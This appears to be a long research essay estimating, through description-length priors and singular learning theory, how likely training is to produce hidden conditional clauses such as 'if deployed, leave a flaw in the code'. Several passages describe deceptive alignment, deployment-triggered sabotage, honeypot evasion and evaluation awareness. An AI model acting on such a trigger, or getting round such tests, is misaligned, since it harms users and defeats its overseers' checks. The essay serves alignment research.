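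If the assistant already has all the necessary skills and the clause only has to combine them, B might take five pointers of 20 bits each, or 100 bits. If one skill is missing and needs a small circuit of 1,000 weights, at one bit per weight, B takes at least 1,000 bits. That circuit is only a billionth of a trillion-parameter model, but under the 2^-L prior it lowers the odds by a factor of about 10^301. Whether the pointer to F takes 20 bits or 50 is then irrelevant.

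A harmful B can have a short description once A is available, just as a string with every bit flipped has a short description given the original. For example, an assistant that ranks treatments from best to worst can give dangerous advice by recommending the last one, which requires a reversal but no new medical knowledge. The penalty on B therefore falls on behaviours that need skills or coordination the network lacks, whether or not they are harmful.

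If training favours short descriptions this strongly, the same preference should also decide which B appears. Networks that acquire a branch should then mostly fall silent, refuse or reverse something, and should rarely carry out elaborate sabotage. Carlsmith draws the corresponding conclusion about goals. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, strong selection for simplicity would produce networks with that goal, even after training that was entirely about gold coins. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the route training takes. Someone who finds the prediction about branches implausible has a reason to doubt the 2^-L prior as well, and with it the odds of 1 to 10^15.

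### Whether the bits describe real networks

Belrose and Pope reject all attempts to infer what training will produce from how simple the candidates are. Like Carlsmith, they object that "simple" can end up meaning only "likely". They also parody this reasoning to show that it leads to the false conclusion that training favours networks that memorise their training examples over networks that generalise. A memorising network can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a generalising network has to behave in complicated ways on them, so the memorising network should be simpler and training should favour it.

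The memorising network in the parody follows the conditional rule "answer correctly, but if the input is new, give the constant answer". Carlsmith replies in a comment on the essay that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function elsewhere seems far from simple. If he is right, the parody wrongly leaves out the description length of the switch, and the fact that networks generalise is some evidence that switches are penalised.

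Belrose and Pope's examples show the limits of that evidence. In one, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers, and it learned to add numbers it had not seen. In another, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. Those networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalise. Ordinary training therefore avoids networks that behave well only on the training data, even though they exist nearby. However, the conditions those networks depend on are long. If the 992 additions are a random selection, specifying them takes about 18,000 bits. The fact that training avoids a switch with an 18,000-bit condition is very little evidence about whether it would avoid a 48-bit clause.

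They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a deceptive network has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. This applies to short clauses too, since a clause about deployment would require the same sort of jump. Networks do learn many sharp changes when the training data require them. For example, adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer. But no training example requires the jump in a silent clause. The gate reads the activations, though, and a subtle difference in the network's input may be large there if the network represents deployment strongly.

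Hubinger replies in the comments below the essay that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. He imagines programs as endless strings of random bits. A program whose logic takes n bits fixes the first n and leaves the rest free, so it occupies a share of 2^-n of the strings. Memorising might take 2n bits of logic, followed by m bits that could specify any behaviour on new inputs. Those m bits allow many ways to memorise, but the shorter program leaves them free too, along with n more. By this count, the simple program occupies a larger share of the strings, so the network generalises. Pope makes the same correction in his llama argument, where he also counts the settings that an unused part of the network leaves open.

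The two disagree about what deception requires. Hubinger uses *a* for the number of bits in the simplest aligned objective and *l* for the number of bits needed to make an objective long-term. A deceptive network can have any long-term objective, so he does not count the further bits needed to specify which one. If *l* is smaller than *a*, deception has the larger share.

A stored clause cannot gain this advantage, because it needs g bits for the pointer and the gate in addition to the a bits that specify A. Even if every possible B counts, its share is 2^-(a+g), compared with 2^-a for the unconditional rule. With 20 bits for the pointer and 8 for the gate's threshold, the unconditional rule's share is about 270 million times larger. Hubinger's accounting, which he uses to show that deceptive goals are likely, therefore favours the unconditional rule over a stored clause.

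Belrose answers that the starting point already heavily favours short programs, and that there is no reason to expect reasoning about idealised computers to carry over to neural networks. She takes arguments about parameters more seriously, though she does not think they work either. Hubinger agrees that the biases of real training are not purely a matter of simplicity, but considers simplicity a reasonable first approximation because networks generally do not overfit. That defence supports a preference for simpler rules but does not establish how strong it is, and the odds are extremely sensitive to its strength. If it took ten bits of description length, not one, to halve the odds in real training, the odds of learning a rule with an extra 50-bit clause rather than the same rule without it would be 1 to 32. If those two rules were the only candidates, about 3 training runs in 100 would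 produce the one with the clause.

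## Whether a network can point at a feature it already has

The figure of 20 bits for a pointer assumes that a description can refer to a feature by its place in a list. In a computer program, if an earlier line stores its result in a variable called "deployed", a later line can test that variable by name. The name stays short however long the calculation is, because the programming language keeps a table of names and memory addresses. A network layer has no such table and receives only a list of numbers. One of its neurons can respond to deployment only if the neuron's incoming weights line up with the direction that earlier layers use to represent deployment.

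### One clause in two codes

An illustration with made-up but realistic figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a network represents 2^20 features, about a million, and each layer passes on 4,096 numbers. One code comes with a codebook that numbers the features, so the pointer is just the number of the deployment feature and takes 20 bits. Another code has no codebook and lists the incoming weights of a neuron that reads the feature, at 10 bits a weight:

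4,096 × 10 = 40,960 bits.

Both codes describe the same neuron. Under the 2^-L prior, the 20-bit pointer makes the conditional rule about a million times less probable, and the 41,000-bit pointer makes it about 10^12,330 times less probable. But the choice of code hardly matters as a share of capacity, because 4,096 weights are only one part in 244 million of a trillion-weight model.

A codebook of about a million directions, at 40,960 bits each, takes about 43 billion bits. The pointer avoids adding those bits only if the world model already contains the codebook. In a sense it does, because the weights that write the deployment feature contain its direction. A short program with access to those weights could copy the direction into a new neuron, so K(v|W) is small.

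Training adjusts each weight in small steps instead of running a program of that kind. When an example requires a stronger response from a neuron, each incoming weight changes in proportion to the activation it carries, so examples with a strong deployment signal could align the neuron with that signal quite quickly. There are no such examples for a clause that has no effect during training. Twenty bits is therefore the right length for a programmer who edits the network by hand, but training may not come close to it.

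### What brings the price down

The network may already have a neuron that reads the feature, since an assistant that represents deployment presumably uses that information for something, such as predicting how a user will reply. A clause could use that neuron's output instead of adding a new reader, but the neuron's 4,096 outgoing weights would still have to push later activations in the direction that starts B. A full gate takes about 82,000 bits in raw weights, and an existing reader only halves that, unless a later part of the network already links the feature to B.

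A reader can also use fewer than ten bits per weight. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites large language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Three possible values require about 1.6 bits per weight, or about 6,500 bits for the whole reader. Storing only the signs requires 4,096 bits, and if the entries of the feature's direction are normally distributed, the vector of signs still has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with that direction.

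A rough match takes fewer bits still. The chance that d random weights reach a cosine of at least c with a given direction is roughly (1 − c²)^(d/2). That corresponds to about

(d/2) × log2(1/(1 − c²))

bits, plus a few more for a factor that the approximation leaves out. For a layer of 4,096 numbers the totals are as follows.

| Cosine with the feature's direction | Bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 |
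| 0.2 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 860 |
| 0.8 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 11,600 |

The more strongly earlier layers write the feature, the less closely the reader's weights have to match its direction. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers varies by about 1 for reasons unrelated to deployment, and the reader's weight vector has length 1. Unrelated content then adds noise of about 1 to the reading. If deployment shifts the activations by 20 units along the feature's direction, the reading shifts by 10 when the weights have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction. With a threshold of 5, noise alone would trigger the reader on about one in 3.5 million inputs, and the reader would miss deployment about as rarely.

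A reader with a cosine of 0.1 registers a shift of 2. If its threshold is 1, it produces B on about 16 per cent of training examples, and training will correct it. If its threshold is 5, it stays inactive in training but responds to only about one deployment input in 740. So the 34-bit reader won't work here for a clause that must stay inactive in training and respond reliably in deployment. If deployment shifted the activations by 50 units instead, a cosine of 0.2 would be enough, and specifying the reader would take 126 bits instead of 860. The number of bits needed to point at a feature depends on the feature's strength, not on how complicated deployment is as a concept.

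Some evidence suggests that trained networks allow short descriptions of new behaviour. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues about RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task, reached 90 per cent of the full model's performance while adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which moved many weights together. At 10 bits each, those numbers take 2,000 bits. But the examples rewarded that change in behaviour, so the finding shows how short a useful change can be, not whether training would find an equally short change that training doesn't reward.

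### The same gate on four measures

People who argue about simplicity sometimes mean different quantities, and how much complexity a gate adds varies a great deal between them.

Hubinger's measure is the length of the network's algorithm written as code. Under this measure, the gate is an if-statement with two names, which takes 48 bits with the earlier illustrative figures. Carlsmith points out that the measure usually depends on having a description of the network that is more abstract than the network itself. If no such description exists, the shortest rewrite is roughly a list of the weights, and the gate again takes tens of thousands of bits.

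Carlsmith often prefers to count parameters, which avoids choosing a programming language and measures a real resource that training has to work with. A new one-neuron gate uses 8,193 parameters: 4,096 incoming weights, 4,096 outgoing weights and a threshold. Carlsmith doesn't specify exactly how to count, and this matters for gates. A clause that changes an existing neuron's outgoing weights uses no additional weights, so a plain count would assign it zero parameters, even though something still has to determine the change.

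The description lengths in the table above come from the volume of parameter space, the measure Pope uses. The outgoing side must align with whatever starts B, so it adds a similar amount.

The weight norm is usually the sum of the squared weights. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours a small norm. The norm of a reader depends on the size of its weights and not on their direction, so a reader for deployment has the same norm as a reader for French. A strongly written feature also lowers the norm of the gate, because small weights are enough to detect it. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) connects the norm with description length by treating the weights as draws from a normal distribution, which gives an approximate length that grows with the squared weights. This approximation counts each weight separately, so copying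 an existing direction does not reduce the length.

Musat proves a much closer connection for looped networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can therefore run any program, and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. If θ is the list of weights and f the function the network computes, then

min ‖θ‖^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f).

The left side adds up the sizes of the weights, each raised to the power p, for the smallest network that computes f. The ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights with their addresses. The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights.

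In a network with a trillion non-zero weights, an address takes about 40 bits. If one neuron represented only deployment and another started B, the gate could consist of two weights and a threshold, which would take roughly 120 bits. Such a network could therefore point at deployment using almost as few bits as a program would. A feature spread over 4,096 neurons would need thousands of addresses.

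The theorem is too coarse to determine how many bits one clause adds. A ratio that approaches 1 in the limit can still be off by 1 per cent at any particular size, and 1 per cent of a trillion bits is 10 billion. Musat also notes that the result describes the best possible network, not the path training takes. The theorem doesn't supply a 2^-L prior either. In very wide looped networks, drawing weights independently at random gives either hardly any networks with a small norm or almost only networks that never produce any output.

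### Half a logarithm per weight

The illustration's figure of 10 bits per weight comes from a standard rule of minimum description length. *Optimal Work Extraction and the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2020) explains that n data points determine a parameter to within about 1/√n. Stating the parameter to that precision takes log2 √n bits, or half of log2(n), and any finer digits would be wasted. The result is about 10 bits for a million data points and about 20 for a trillion.

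Grünwald gives the full expression for a model with k parameters:

(k/2) × log(n/2π) + log ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ + o(1).

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish one parameter setting from nearby ones, and o(1) goes to zero as n grows. Grünwald interprets the whole expression as the logarithm of the number of distributions in the model that can be told apart with n data points. For a gate with 8,193 weights and a million examples, the rule gives a code length of 82,000 bits, which increases as the training set grows.

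The rule is doubtful for neural networks. It assumes a regular model, in which every parameter setting produces a different distribution. But swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged. If a neuron never fires, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the outputs. At such points |I(θ)| is zero and the expression breaks down. Models like this are called singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to analyze them.

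Urdshals and colleagues use that theory to replace k/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The leading term of the description length is then λ log2(n) bits. In a model with two parameters that both matter, λ is 1, which gives 20 bits at a million examples. If only one matters, λ is 1/2, which gives 10 bits. A more complicated shape they draw has a λ of 1/4, which gives 5 bits.

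They tested the idea on the Pythia language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values needed with an estimate of λ. The two rose together almost linearly over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that λ tracks how much information the weights hold as a whole. It doesn't help much with a single clause, because a test that tolerates a loss increase of 0.5 could hardly detect a few hundred bits. They also warn that their estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings used.

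The theory implies that if a clause's gate neuron outputs zero on every training input, with some margin, the gate's description length does not grow with n. Small changes to any of its 8,193 weights leave every training output unchanged, so the training loss is flat in all of those directions and the gate adds nothing to λ. The half-log-n rule gives 82,000 bits for the same gate because it assumes that the data constrain every weight. Grünwald's counting interpretation leads to the same result as the theory, because different settings of a silent gate do not produce distributions that the training data could distinguish.

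Even so, the clause takes some bits to specify. The code that Urdshals and colleagues construct gives a short codeword to behaviour that fills a large volume of parameter space, but it groups weight settings by how they behave on data like the training data. The conditional and unconditional rules behave identically on such data, so they share a codeword. To measure how many bits the clause adds, we have to divide that shared volume according to what the networks do when F(x) = 1 and compare the parts. The difference is a fixed number of bits, of the kind in the table of cosines, and more training data of the same sort would change it little.

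### What small networks show about the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) followed up their experiments with random weights in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which measured how the volume divides between functions when every possible input is counted. Their network had 10 layers of 40 neurons and turned 7 bits into a single bit, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions, again measuring complexity by how far a function's outputs could be compressed.

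The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^-K, where K is its complexity on that measure. The number of functions grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and a random draw was about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. The team then weakened the bias, which earlier work had mostly failed to do. In networks with a particular activation function, drawing the initial weights from a much wider distribution makes complicated functions more common. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average one, but after training on 64 of the inputs, these networks did markedly worse on the other 64 when the target was simple.

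These results bear on how many bits it takes to halve a rule's odds. If the prior fell as 2^-αK with α well below 1, complicated functions would outweigh simple ones by their number, and the network would generalise badly. Mingard and colleagues think that even a slightly smaller exponent would probably hurt generalisation. The earlier example of ten bits per halving corresponds to an α of 0.1, so the penalty in small networks seems to be steep. Training also gave much the same distribution of functions as random draws that fit the data. In networks trained with the ordinary bias, the most frequent function was typically simpler than the target. These networks left out structure that the examples did not require, as one would expect for a silent clause if every branch carries a penalty.

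But these networks started from random weights and had no world model, so the experiment could not show whether pointing at an existing feature takes a shorter description. The researchers also trained on random selections from the 128 inputs. A closer test would train only on the 64 inputs whose first bit is 0 and then check what the network does when the first bit is 1. Even that test would use a condition supplied directly in the input rather than a feature the network had learned. The results may also apply less to large models, because Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in systems like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the one they measured.

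### Which language counts

All these description lengths depend on what the code treats as basic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue", which describes anything that is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the rest. Goodman argued that defining "grue" requires a date only because we start from green and blue. He added a second word, "bleen", with the colours reversed. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise.

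The choice of language can likewise reverse which of the assistant's two rules needs a conditional clause. Let A* mean "A in training and B in deployment", and let B* mean "B in training and A in deployment". In a language where A* and B* are the basic behaviours, the conditional rule is "do A*", and the unconditional rule becomes "do A*, but if deployed do B*".

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, have an example in numbers. A function on the numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which predicts 0 for 0. But

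f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well and predicts 9. The added product is zero on every example seen, much like a clause that is silent in training. Both functions belong to families of 361 members, one made up of straight lines and the other of cubics that share their two leading terms. Within its own family, each takes about 8.5 bits. The second family looks contrived to us, but the three examples give no grounds for that judgement.

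Changing languages can alter Kolmogorov complexity by up to a constant, which is the length of a translator from one language to the other. A translator from the language of A* and B* into the ordinary one only has to define those two behaviours, using a gate and references to F, A and B. It is therefore about as long as the clause whose length is in question, so a result that holds "up to a constant" cannot decide which rule is simpler. Carlsmith describes a view he calls simplicity realism, on which different measures all track one objective simplicity, if imperfectly. His impression is that the measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume the view. The measures plainly disagree about how much a gate adds to a rule's description length.

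The trained network's own features are a natural choice of language, since nobody picks them to suit an argument. A typical assistant would have machinery for A, which it uses on every training example, and perhaps a feature for deployment, but no single piece of machinery for A*. In that language the unconditional rule is shorter, so Goodman's symmetry disappears. The clause that refers to F is also short, because F is one of the language's basic terms.

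Ebtekar and colleagues offer a theory that supports something like this. They replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner already has. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest pointer to a piece of information. For *Hamlet*, the pointer might be the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads the play, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows it by heart. For a pretrained model, they allow the vantage point to include the weights. The deployment feature could then have a pointer of about 20 bits, which is what the argument that the clause adds little description length requires. But their ideal learner uses a 2^-L prior over programs, so even a clause this short would lower a program's prior probability by a factor of a million or more.

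Unlike a network, the ideal learner is a program with unlimited time and a tape of stored information, and it can fetch anything on the tape by its address. A network layer has to find a feature by lining up its weights with it. Ebtekar and colleagues report a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks an unexpectedly large region of parameter space computes functions a much narrower network could also compute. This bias towards needing fewer neurons counts against an added gate, but it is little evidence about how briefly a network can refer to a feature it already has. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods. The features available to point at also change during training. There are no learned features at the start, so a clause that formed early would have to include the computation of F,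 while one that formed during fine-tuning could use what pretraining had built.

A feature can exist somewhere in a network's activation space and still take many bits to point at. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. It is useless as a source of information because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself, unless the librarians had put that book on an altar. Similarly, a 4,096-dimensional space contains a direction for any reader one might specify, but picking out an arbitrary direction takes thousands of bits. It takes hundreds or fewer only if the network itself marks out the direction, by writing strongly along it or by already having neurons that read it.

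## One particular clause or any clause at all

Predicting that an assistant will learn "if deployed, leave a flaw in the code" is much more specific than predicting that it will learn some clause or other. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a town where each of a thousand people is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about a half, and adding "with brown hair and a dog" makes the probability much lower. People arguing about how much description length a clause adds often confuse the specific prediction with the general one, although their probabilities can differ by a factor of a billion.

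### Adding up the clauses

Some invented figures illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose an assistant's network represents 2^20 condition features (about a million) and can already produce 2^10 alternative behaviours (about a thousand). Under a uniform code, which gives every item on a list an address of the same length, a clause needs 20 bits to pick out the feature F and 10 to pick out the behaviour B. If the gate takes another 10, each conditional rule is 40 bits longer than the unconditional rule. If each extra bit halves a rule's weight, each conditional rule has 2^-40 of the unconditional rule's weight, or about one trillionth.

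But there are 2^20 × 2^10 = 2^30 such rules, and together they weigh

2^30 × 2^-40 = 2^-10,

or 1/1,024 of the unconditional rule. If training picked rules in proportion to these weights, about one run in a thousand would produce a clause of some kind.

The 20 bits for the pointer have dropped out of the total, because a list of a million features needs 20-bit addresses but also offers a million different clauses. The bits for B drop out for the same reason. The gate's 10 bits remain, since every conditional rule needs a gate whatever it tests. More generally, if the gate takes g bits and the addresses of F and B take ℓ(F) and ℓ(B) bits, the total is

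2^-g × Σ 2^-ℓ(F) × Σ 2^-ℓ(B),

with one sum over all features and the other over all behaviours. Each sum equals 1 in any code that leaves no codeword unused. Doubling the number of features therefore changes nothing, because there are twice as many clauses and each has half the weight. Even the gate counts in full only if a single setting works. If 8 of its 1,024 settings worked, the total would rise to 2^-7.

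This sum over clauses weights each rule by its length, so it doesn't grow just because there are more candidates. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope criticise counting that treats every candidate as equally likely. For the network that learned to add four-digit numbers, they count every possible function from pairs of numbers to answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 training examples right, and nearly all of them are wrong almost everywhere else. If every function were equally likely, the network would almost never have learned to add.

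The combined weight of the conditional rules depends heavily on how strongly training favours short rules. If a rule's weight falls as 2^-αL, where L is its length and α the strength of the bias, their total weight relative to the unconditional rule is 2^(30 − 40α). At α = 0.75 the conditional rules together weigh as much as the unconditional one. At α = 0.5 they weigh about a thousand times as much, although each one is still a million times less probable than the unconditional rule. A moderately weaker bias could make it almost certain that a network has some clause while leaving every particular clause very unlikely. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that α is close to 1, but only for small networks.

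### What the training data rule out

Most of these conditional rules would not fit the training data. If F is true on one training example, the rule produces B there, which is a mistake unless B happens to match A on that example. A description of the data can correct the mistake, but it takes about 20 bits just to identify which of a million examples to correct, and those bits cut the rule's weight by a factor of a million. Almost all the remaining weight therefore belongs to clauses whose conditions are never true in training. If one feature in 16 is never true in training, 2^26 conditional rules are left, and their total weight falls from 2^-10 to 2^-14.

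| Clauses counted | Number of rules | Combined weight, with the unconditional rule at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One given F, one given B | 1 | 2^-40 (1 in 1.1 trillion) |
| One given F, any B | 2^10 | 2^-30 (1 in 1.1 billion) |
| Any F that is silent in training, any B | 2^26 | 2^-14 (1 in 16,384) |
| Any F, any B, before training | 2^30 | 2^-10 (1 in 1,024) |

In more varied training environments, more of a network's features affect its behavior. The network that went right instead of looking for the gold coin behaved as if it had the rule "get the coin, but if the coin is not at the right-hand edge, go right". That condition has no effect until developers move the coin. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives another example, a network whose goal might be the reward recorded in a computer rather than what people want from it. Developers can change the recorded reward, keep people's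 instructions the same, and see which one the network follows.

New environments can't rule out a clause that depends on a feature distinguishing training from deployment, because every example a developer adds becomes a training example. Suppose 16 of the 65,536 silent features mark this difference, and the developer adds ten new kinds of environment, each of which triggers half of the other features that are still silent. The number of other silent features falls from 65,520 to about 64. The total weight of the surviving clauses drops from 1 in 16,384 to about 1 in 13 million, but the weight of the deployment clauses stays at about 1 in 67 million. Their share of the surviving clauses therefore rises from one in 4,096 to one in five. Varied training makes the network less likely to have a clause at all, but makes any clause it does have much more likely to be about deployment.

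Hubinger thinks that continuing to train the assistant while people use it doesn't remove the problem. For him, training lasts until the network can take a catastrophic action that feedback would come too late to correct. The condition to worry about is then "such an action is possible now", and developers can't train the network on a real case of it without risking the catastrophe.

They can include imitations, though, and a convincing one might trigger the clause, as the staged customer conversations might. Hubinger calls such tests honeypots. He expects them to expose some early deceptive networks and to stop working once networks can recognise them. He also expects that retraining a network after it has been caught would mostly make it more careful about when to defect, since that is a smaller change than replacing its goal. A stored clause can be repaired in the same two ways, because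 making its condition stricter fits the new example as well as deleting the clause does. Deletion saves 40 bits, so the 2^-L prior strongly favours it. Hubinger's expectation depends on training making the smallest change to the network instead of finding the shortest rule.

Varied environments also do much less against combinations of features. If two features are each true on one training example in 10,000, independently of each other, both are true on one in 100 million. A training set of a million examples has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing such a case, so the clause "if F1 and F2" can stay silent even though neither feature is. The extra pointer takes another 20 bits, but it cancels when one adds up all the pairs. If the "and" takes 5 bits and half of all pairs are silent, these clauses together weigh

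2^-10 × 2^-5 × 2^-1 = 2^-16,

which is about 200 times as much as all the single-feature clauses left after the ten new environments. To make "some clause" really improbable, a developer would have to vary combinations of circumstances as well as the circumstances themselves, and there are far too many combinations to cover.

### A class and its simplest member

Hubinger first counts the ways to belong to each class. In his analogy about people who follow the Bible, there is only one way to have exactly God's values, several ways to be devoted to the text, and a huge number of ways to want something else and obey out of fear. He then switches to comparing the simplest objective in each class, arguing that this approximates the whole class well under a simplicity prior. The approximation would be very bad in the illustration above, because all the surviving clauses are equally long. The simplest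 one has a weight of 2^-40, while the class has a weight of 2^-14, about 67 million times as much.

Carlsmith warns against the reverse mistake of concluding from a class's large weight that its members are simple. Gas molecules in a box are easier to spread roughly evenly than to gather in one corner, because many more arrangements count as even. People sometimes call the even spread simpler for that reason, but any one of those arrangements could take a very long description. He suspects that some people who call deceptive goals simple mean only that training can easily land somewhere among them. Similarly, the surviving clauses have the combined weight of a single 14-bit clause, but each network in the class is 40 bits longer than the network with the unconditional rule.

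Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, addresses the worry that the simplest objects in a set might have negligible probability compared with the complicated ones combined. Under the universal prior, which gives x the weight 2^-K(x), he proves that the set's total weight is close to that of its simplest member unless the set is "exotic". One exotic set contains only the k-bit strings whose complexity is about k. Each weighs only about 2^-k, but there are so many that their total weight is large. Picking them out requires knowing which programs eventually halt, which no program can work out in general, and Levin argues that neither nature nor technology can produce such a set. *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (2022) proves a similar result for a universal prior over infinite sequences.

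The set of clauses that survive training isn't exotic, since a program can run every rule on the training data and keep the ones that fit. Levin's theorem is compatible with the illustration because the universal prior gives features addresses of different lengths. A program can refer to feature number 1 or feature number 2^19 in far fewer than 20 bits. If one feature in 16 is silent and the silent ones are scattered at random, the first silent one is typically around number 16. Its address takes about 4 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, and those 4 bits match the factor of 16 by which the filter reduced the total.

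*The EL Theorem* (2019) extends the result to any computable measure, including the uniform code. It implies that a non-exotic set with a total weight of 2^-14 has a member that a program could describe in roughly 14 bits, given the code, even though the code uses 40 bits for that member. These theorems explain why Hubinger's shortcut fails under a uniform code, but their error terms could easily be larger than 14 bits, so we can't use them to calculate how many bits a clause takes.

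Carlsmith thinks the best simplicity argument for deceptive goals relies on some concepts having shorter addresses than others. The goal that developers intend might be at location 12,634 in the network's list of concepts, while any long-term goal would suffice for deception, including one at a location between 1 and 100. The same reasoning applies to clauses, since a class with many possible conditions is more likely to include one with a short address.

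The same distinction affects how much a safety measure achieves. Hubinger considers ruling out networks whose deception is obvious in their written reasoning, and guesses that the next simplest deceptive network is only about two bits longer. If a class gets most of its weight from its simplest member, excluding that member reduces the class's weight by a factor of about four, or two bits. Under a uniform code, excluding one clause out of 2^26 makes practically no difference, so a measure has to remove whole groups of clauses to have a noticeable effect.

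### What the total leaves out

Most of the surviving clauses would never matter. Some test for things that may never happen in use, such as a message in an extinct language, and some switch on a harmless B, such as answering in capital letters. If one silent feature in 1,000 ever becomes true in use and one behaviour in 100 is harmful, the dangerous clauses have a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, about 1 in 1.6 billion. Deployment clauses make up a large part of this dangerous weight because their condition becomes true as soon as people start using the assistant.

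The uniform code is also an assumption, which Belrose and Pope would reject. They argue that treating possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one divides them up. For example, if every final orientation of a falling die were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on their corners. The total weight of the deployment clauses similarly depends on how the network divides deployment into features. With one feature for deployment, the total is 2^-30. With 256 narrower features, for deployment in banks, hospitals and so on, it is 2^-22.

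Carlsmith defends a looser version of this reasoning in a comment on his essay. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian, and we know nothing about Bob's tastes, Carlsmith thinks we should assign a hefty probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food. He agrees that learning about Bob's tastes could quickly override the count. The equivalent for clauses would be learning which features a network can refer to in few bits. If deployment had a 5-bit address, its clauses alone would weigh 2^-15, half as much as all the silent features together under the uniform code. Carlsmith also mentions that concepts may be easier to reuse if they were prominent in training. A feature that was never active in training might then have an unusually long address, and the filter would remove much more than 15/16 of the weight.

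Cancelling the pointer also requires a code in which every address leads to a feature. Weights don't form such a code, because most directions in a layer don't match any feature. If aiming a neuron at a strongly written feature takes 126 bits, as in the earlier estimate for a layer of 4,096 numbers, a million features cover only 2^20 × 2^-126 = 2^-106 of the possible settings. If any of a million spare neurons could serve as the reader, this fraction rises to 2^-86. About 86 of the pointer's 126 bits therefore stay in the total, and even "some clause or other" is extremely improbable.

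## Whether "deployed" and "unobserved" are features models represent

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's network computes a deployment feature, so a clause only has to point at it. This requires that the feature exist, that later layers can read it where the network selects a behaviour, and that it indicate deployment correctly almost every time. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for such features in language models. They have found signals, but it is often unclear what the signals represent, and the published ones are far less accurate than a short clause would require.

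### Facts a network computes and facts it could infer

A language model computes whether each message is in French because it needs this to predict the next word. A clause that tests for French can reuse the result, so K(F|W) is close to zero.

A model could work out many other facts but normally doesn't. Hubinger expects capable systems to be able to tell training from deployment, and the cues he mentions include the year and whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. If someone found the factors and a message contained them, a model with enough steps could multiply them to confirm the claim, but it would have no reason to look for factors when a customer wants a spreadsheet fixed. A clause that depends on RSA-2048 therefore needs a pointer and a gate, and it also has to start the check on every input and put the result where the gate can read it.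 If the network already has a general routine for reasoning about questions, picking out the question might take only 20 bits and starting the routine 10, but the 2^-L prior penalises those 30 bits too.

The year is a less clear case. A language model probably estimates the date quite often, because the date helps it predict prices and the names of office-holders. The condition "if the year is later than any in the training data" might then need little more than a threshold on that estimate. But the training data contain forecasts and science fiction, which could trigger the condition.

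Some facts leave no trace in the input, so no clause of any length can test for them. If a developer records a customer's request and later sends the assistant identical text as a test, a rule that works only from the input must treat the two alike. One proposal would exploit this by training networks only in synthetic worlds drawn from the same distribution as the world they would later work in. Hubinger replied that he doubted anyone could build a competitive system that way, because access to internet text alone reveals so much.

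Asking a model whether it is looking at a test shows only whether it can infer the answer. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, cites Needham and colleagues' result of about 0.83 for leading models in 2025, compared with about 0.92 for people. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 37 open-weight models a similar task. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, and models with up to 2 billion parameters were close to guessing.

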